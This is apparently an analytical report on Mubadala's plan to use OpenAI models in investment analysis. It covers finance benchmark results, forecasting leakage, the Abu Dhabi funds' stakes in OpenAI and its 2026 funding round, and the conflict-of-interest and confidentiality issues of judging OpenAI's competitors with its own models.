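A model can run thousands of these cases, but it also has to estimate how likely they are. If slower growth and a lower multiple each have a 20% chance and are unrelated, both will happen 4% of the time. If the same recession would cause both, the chance of both is close to 20%. A model that treats the risks as unrelated will make the purchase look much safer than it is.

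The final step is to write the paper for the investment committee. A model can draft it quickly and write the case against buying, which staff who have spent months on a deal may be reluctant to do. But if the model missed the warehouse sale at the start, $100 million will appear in the paper as ordinary profit, and the committee will have no reason to question it. The fund should therefore have a person check the few figures that determine the price against the original documents.

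### How well models analyse companies

AI models do very well in finance exams. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested several models on mock papers for the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, a qualification many investment professionals hold. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on the first of the three levels, and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on the second. But analysts also have to find the relevant facts, which exam questions supply.

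Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested that harder task in 2025 with 537 questions written by finance experts. The models could search the web and the database of American company filings. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 46.8% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $3.79 each. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 61% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a version of the same test.

Models have improved faster at building spreadsheets. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 averaged 87.3% on modelling tasks of the kind a junior investment banker might do, up from 68.4% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI designed and marked this test itself. Models released later in 2026 are considerably stronger, so all these scores probably understate the ability of the models Mubadala could use now. The scores still suggest that building the forecast is easier for a model than finding the note about the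 warehouse.

Forecasting skill is harder to measure because a model's training data may include the outcomes. Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) found that a model could recall exact past values of stock indices and economic data from its training period. Telling the model to ignore later events did not solve the problem, and it could often identify the company in a text after the researchers had removed the name. If Mubadala tests a model on its own 2015 deals, the model may appear to predict a company's success when it is recalling it from training data. A fair test needs deals whose results came after the model's training, or private companies that nobody wrote about.

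Models can also be biased towards certain investments. Hoyoung Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models balanced evidence for and against buying various shares. Most models favoured technology companies and large companies, and their initial recommendations often stayed the same as the contrary evidence grew. This bias is a drawback for a fund that already has a lot of money in technology.

Even an excellent model may not give Mubadala much advantage over competing buyers, because they can buy the same one. Mubadala's records from almost 25 years of investing are harder to copy. It could learn things its rivals can't by using a system to compare each new proposal with what earlier ones promised and delivered.

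### What other state investors have reported

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, has published some of the most detailed claims. In 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's Claude had raised productivity by about 20%, equivalent to 213,000 hours a year, or about 300 hours for each of its roughly 700 employees. The fund probably calculated the hours by multiplying its total working time by the 20% estimate, so they aren't separate evidence.

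The fund also reported saving about $100 million a year in trading costs with AI and hoped to reach $400 million. This claim is stronger because a fund can compare the prices it pays before and after a change, although market conditions also affect those prices. However, Mubadala's agreement is about choosing investments rather than executing trades.

The Norwegian fund uses AI in a way closer to Mubadala's plan, to screen companies newly added to its share portfolio for signs of corruption, fraud or forced labour. It says it sold some of them before the wider market reacted. Singapore's GIC says it uses AI to question investment proposals before its committee decides on them. Neither fund has shown that AI improved its overall returns, and it may be several more years before anyone can.

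### Abu Dhabi's stakes in OpenAI

MGX is the Abu Dhabi fund with a publicly known direct stake in OpenAI. It first invested in October 2024, seven months after its launch:

| Date | What MGX did | OpenAI's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Joined a funding round | $157 billion |
| October 2025 | Bought shares from current and former employees | $500 billion |
| March 2026 | Co-led part of a funding round | $852 billion |
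| November 2026 | Joined a funding round | $1.25 trillion |

The price of MGX's first shares has risen a great deal, but less than OpenAI's eightfold rise in valuation, because OpenAI has issued new shares since MGX bought them. MGX has not published the size of its stake.

MGX's part in the March round was smaller than "co-led" suggests. OpenAI raised $122 billion and named MGX among six co-leads (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That leaves about $12 billion for everyone else. MGX and four other firms led about $10 billion of it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026).

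Mubadala is not on OpenAI's list of investors in the March round, but it has an indirect interest in OpenAI through MGX. It is a founding partner of MGX and committed more capital to it in 2025. In 2024 a Mubadala company also bought about $500 million of shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Anthropic was then worth less than $20 billion. If Mubadala kept those shares, it may have gained more from Anthropic's success than from OpenAI's.

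### The funding round of autumn 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early October MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might provide up to $10 billion. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, but OpenAI had no lead investor and presented its price as fixed.

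Investors objected. OpenAI had told them in September that its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). Anthropic was about to list its shares, which would require it to publish detailed accounts. OpenAI wanted to close its funding round first and avoid a direct comparison, according to a Reuters report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*.

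In late October OpenAI cut the valuation for its funding round to $1.25 trillion. UAE investors and the American firm Coatue were leading the round, and OpenAI wanted signatures by the end of the following week, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. OpenAI signed its agreements in Abu Dhabi just after that deadline, on Monday 2 November. Dina also relayed a single-source report that OpenAI was negotiating to buy more computing from the UAE. On 3 November, when the expected total was still $20 billion to $30 billion, Lee (2026) covered both the signings and the regional funds' talks in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

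Investors paid in the first $11 billion on 6 November. MGX and SoftBank took part, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). OpenAI could raise up to $9 billion more in the same round, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

Anthropic's listing went ahead later that month at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion some had expected. Landymore reports that it raised $81 billion, while *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than $100 billion. Either sum is several times what OpenAI was seeking.

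On 1 December OpenAI was still trying to complete the $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). It had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time, and a financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing backers. In mid-November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) had relayed a higher figure of $15 billion from CNBC. The extra $4 billion may have been money that investors had promised but not yet paid. Neither MGX's share nor the total from UAE funds was public by early December.

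OpenAI needs the money. Its operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, Landymore reported, which is more than the first payment. Some of that loss may be non-cash costs, such as paying staff in shares. But the company also had more than $665 billion of commitments for chips and data centres, according to Deutscher.

### Whether the investment explains the purchases

Companies often invest in businesses they trade with. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the investments by Amazon and Nvidia alongside a partnership with Amazon and new computing capacity from Nvidia. Any very large fund will also own shares in some of its suppliers. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including shares in Microsoft, but this doesn't suggest that it buys office software to raise Microsoft's share price.

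Abu Dhabi would also lose money if it bought OpenAI's products only to support its investment. Suppose its organisations paid OpenAI $200 million a year for something worthless. Investors value OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its annualised revenue, so the extra sales might add $5 billion to its value. If Abu Dhabi owned 1% of the company, it would gain $50 million on paper from spending $200 million. It would need a stake of more than 4% to make a profit, and even then it would have to sell the shares before other investors noticed what it was doing.

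Some of the business discussions probably began before this funding round, since Altman had already planned meetings in Abu Dhabi for June, months before the round began. This offers an innocent explanation for the suspicious-looking timing. Abu Dhabi has also hedged by investing in OpenAI's competitors through MGX, which owns stakes in Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanciuc.

The calculation leaves out the value of publicity. In late October OpenAI was trying to persuade doubtful investors that large organisations wanted its products. A state oil company and a $385 billion fund signed agreements on the same day, without disclosing what they would pay. If that news had raised OpenAI's valuation by 1%, the gain would have been $12.5 billion, far more than the likely value of any contract. There is no evidence that anyone arranged the signings for this purpose, and investors still hesitated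 afterwards.

Some of the money MGX invests in OpenAI may also return to Abu Dhabi through G42. OpenAI pays for computing in the UAE, and G42, which builds the data centres, is a founding partner of MGX. G42 could then report sales to an American customer that Abu Dhabi had partly funded. MGX supplied only a small part of the money OpenAI raised in 2026, so its investment would account for little of OpenAI's spending. The arrangement would matter more for G42, whose sales abroad are supposed to show that the UAE can earn a living from AI.

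The investment is therefore a poor explanation for why Abu Dhabi signed, but it makes the agreements weaker evidence of demand for OpenAI's products. HP's decision to extend its use of Frontier is better evidence, because no investor in OpenAI is known to control HP. Mubadala's choice is especially hard to interpret because Mubadala also owns shares in G42, the parent of its other supplier.

OpenAI's planned share listing in 2027 may not reveal how much the Abu Dhabi buyers pay it. American rules require a company to disclose large transactions with anyone who owns more than 5% of its shares, and to report how much of its revenue comes from any customer that provides at least 10%. Abu Dhabi could easily be below both limits. The simplest remedy would be for the buyers to publish the amounts, as ADNOC did for ENERGYai.

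### Using OpenAI's models to judge its competitors

Mubadala could face a conflict of interest in its daily work if it uses OpenAI's models to assess a company that competes with OpenAI. The problem extends beyond a few AI laboratories to the many software companies that would be worth less if OpenAI could copy their products.

A model's assessments might be biased towards the company that developed it. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models and people, even when human judges saw no difference in quality. Judging a summary is very different from valuing a company, so the study shows only that the risk is worth testing for. Mubadala could give the same documents to models from two developers and have its staff examine any large differences between their answers.

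Confidentiality is probably the bigger problem. Before a sale, the seller usually opens its records to bidders who promise to keep them secret. An AI company would have good reason to object if a bidder put the company's customer list and technical plans into a system run by OpenAI, a competitor. The company may not want to rely on OpenAI's standard promise not to train on such material. Even knowing that Mubadala is studying a particular company could be valuable to OpenAI.

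Mubadala could avoid most of this by keeping such deals off OpenAI's systems and using an open model on its own computers. It would need to decide in advance which companies count as competitors, because an analyst can't take documents back after uploading them.
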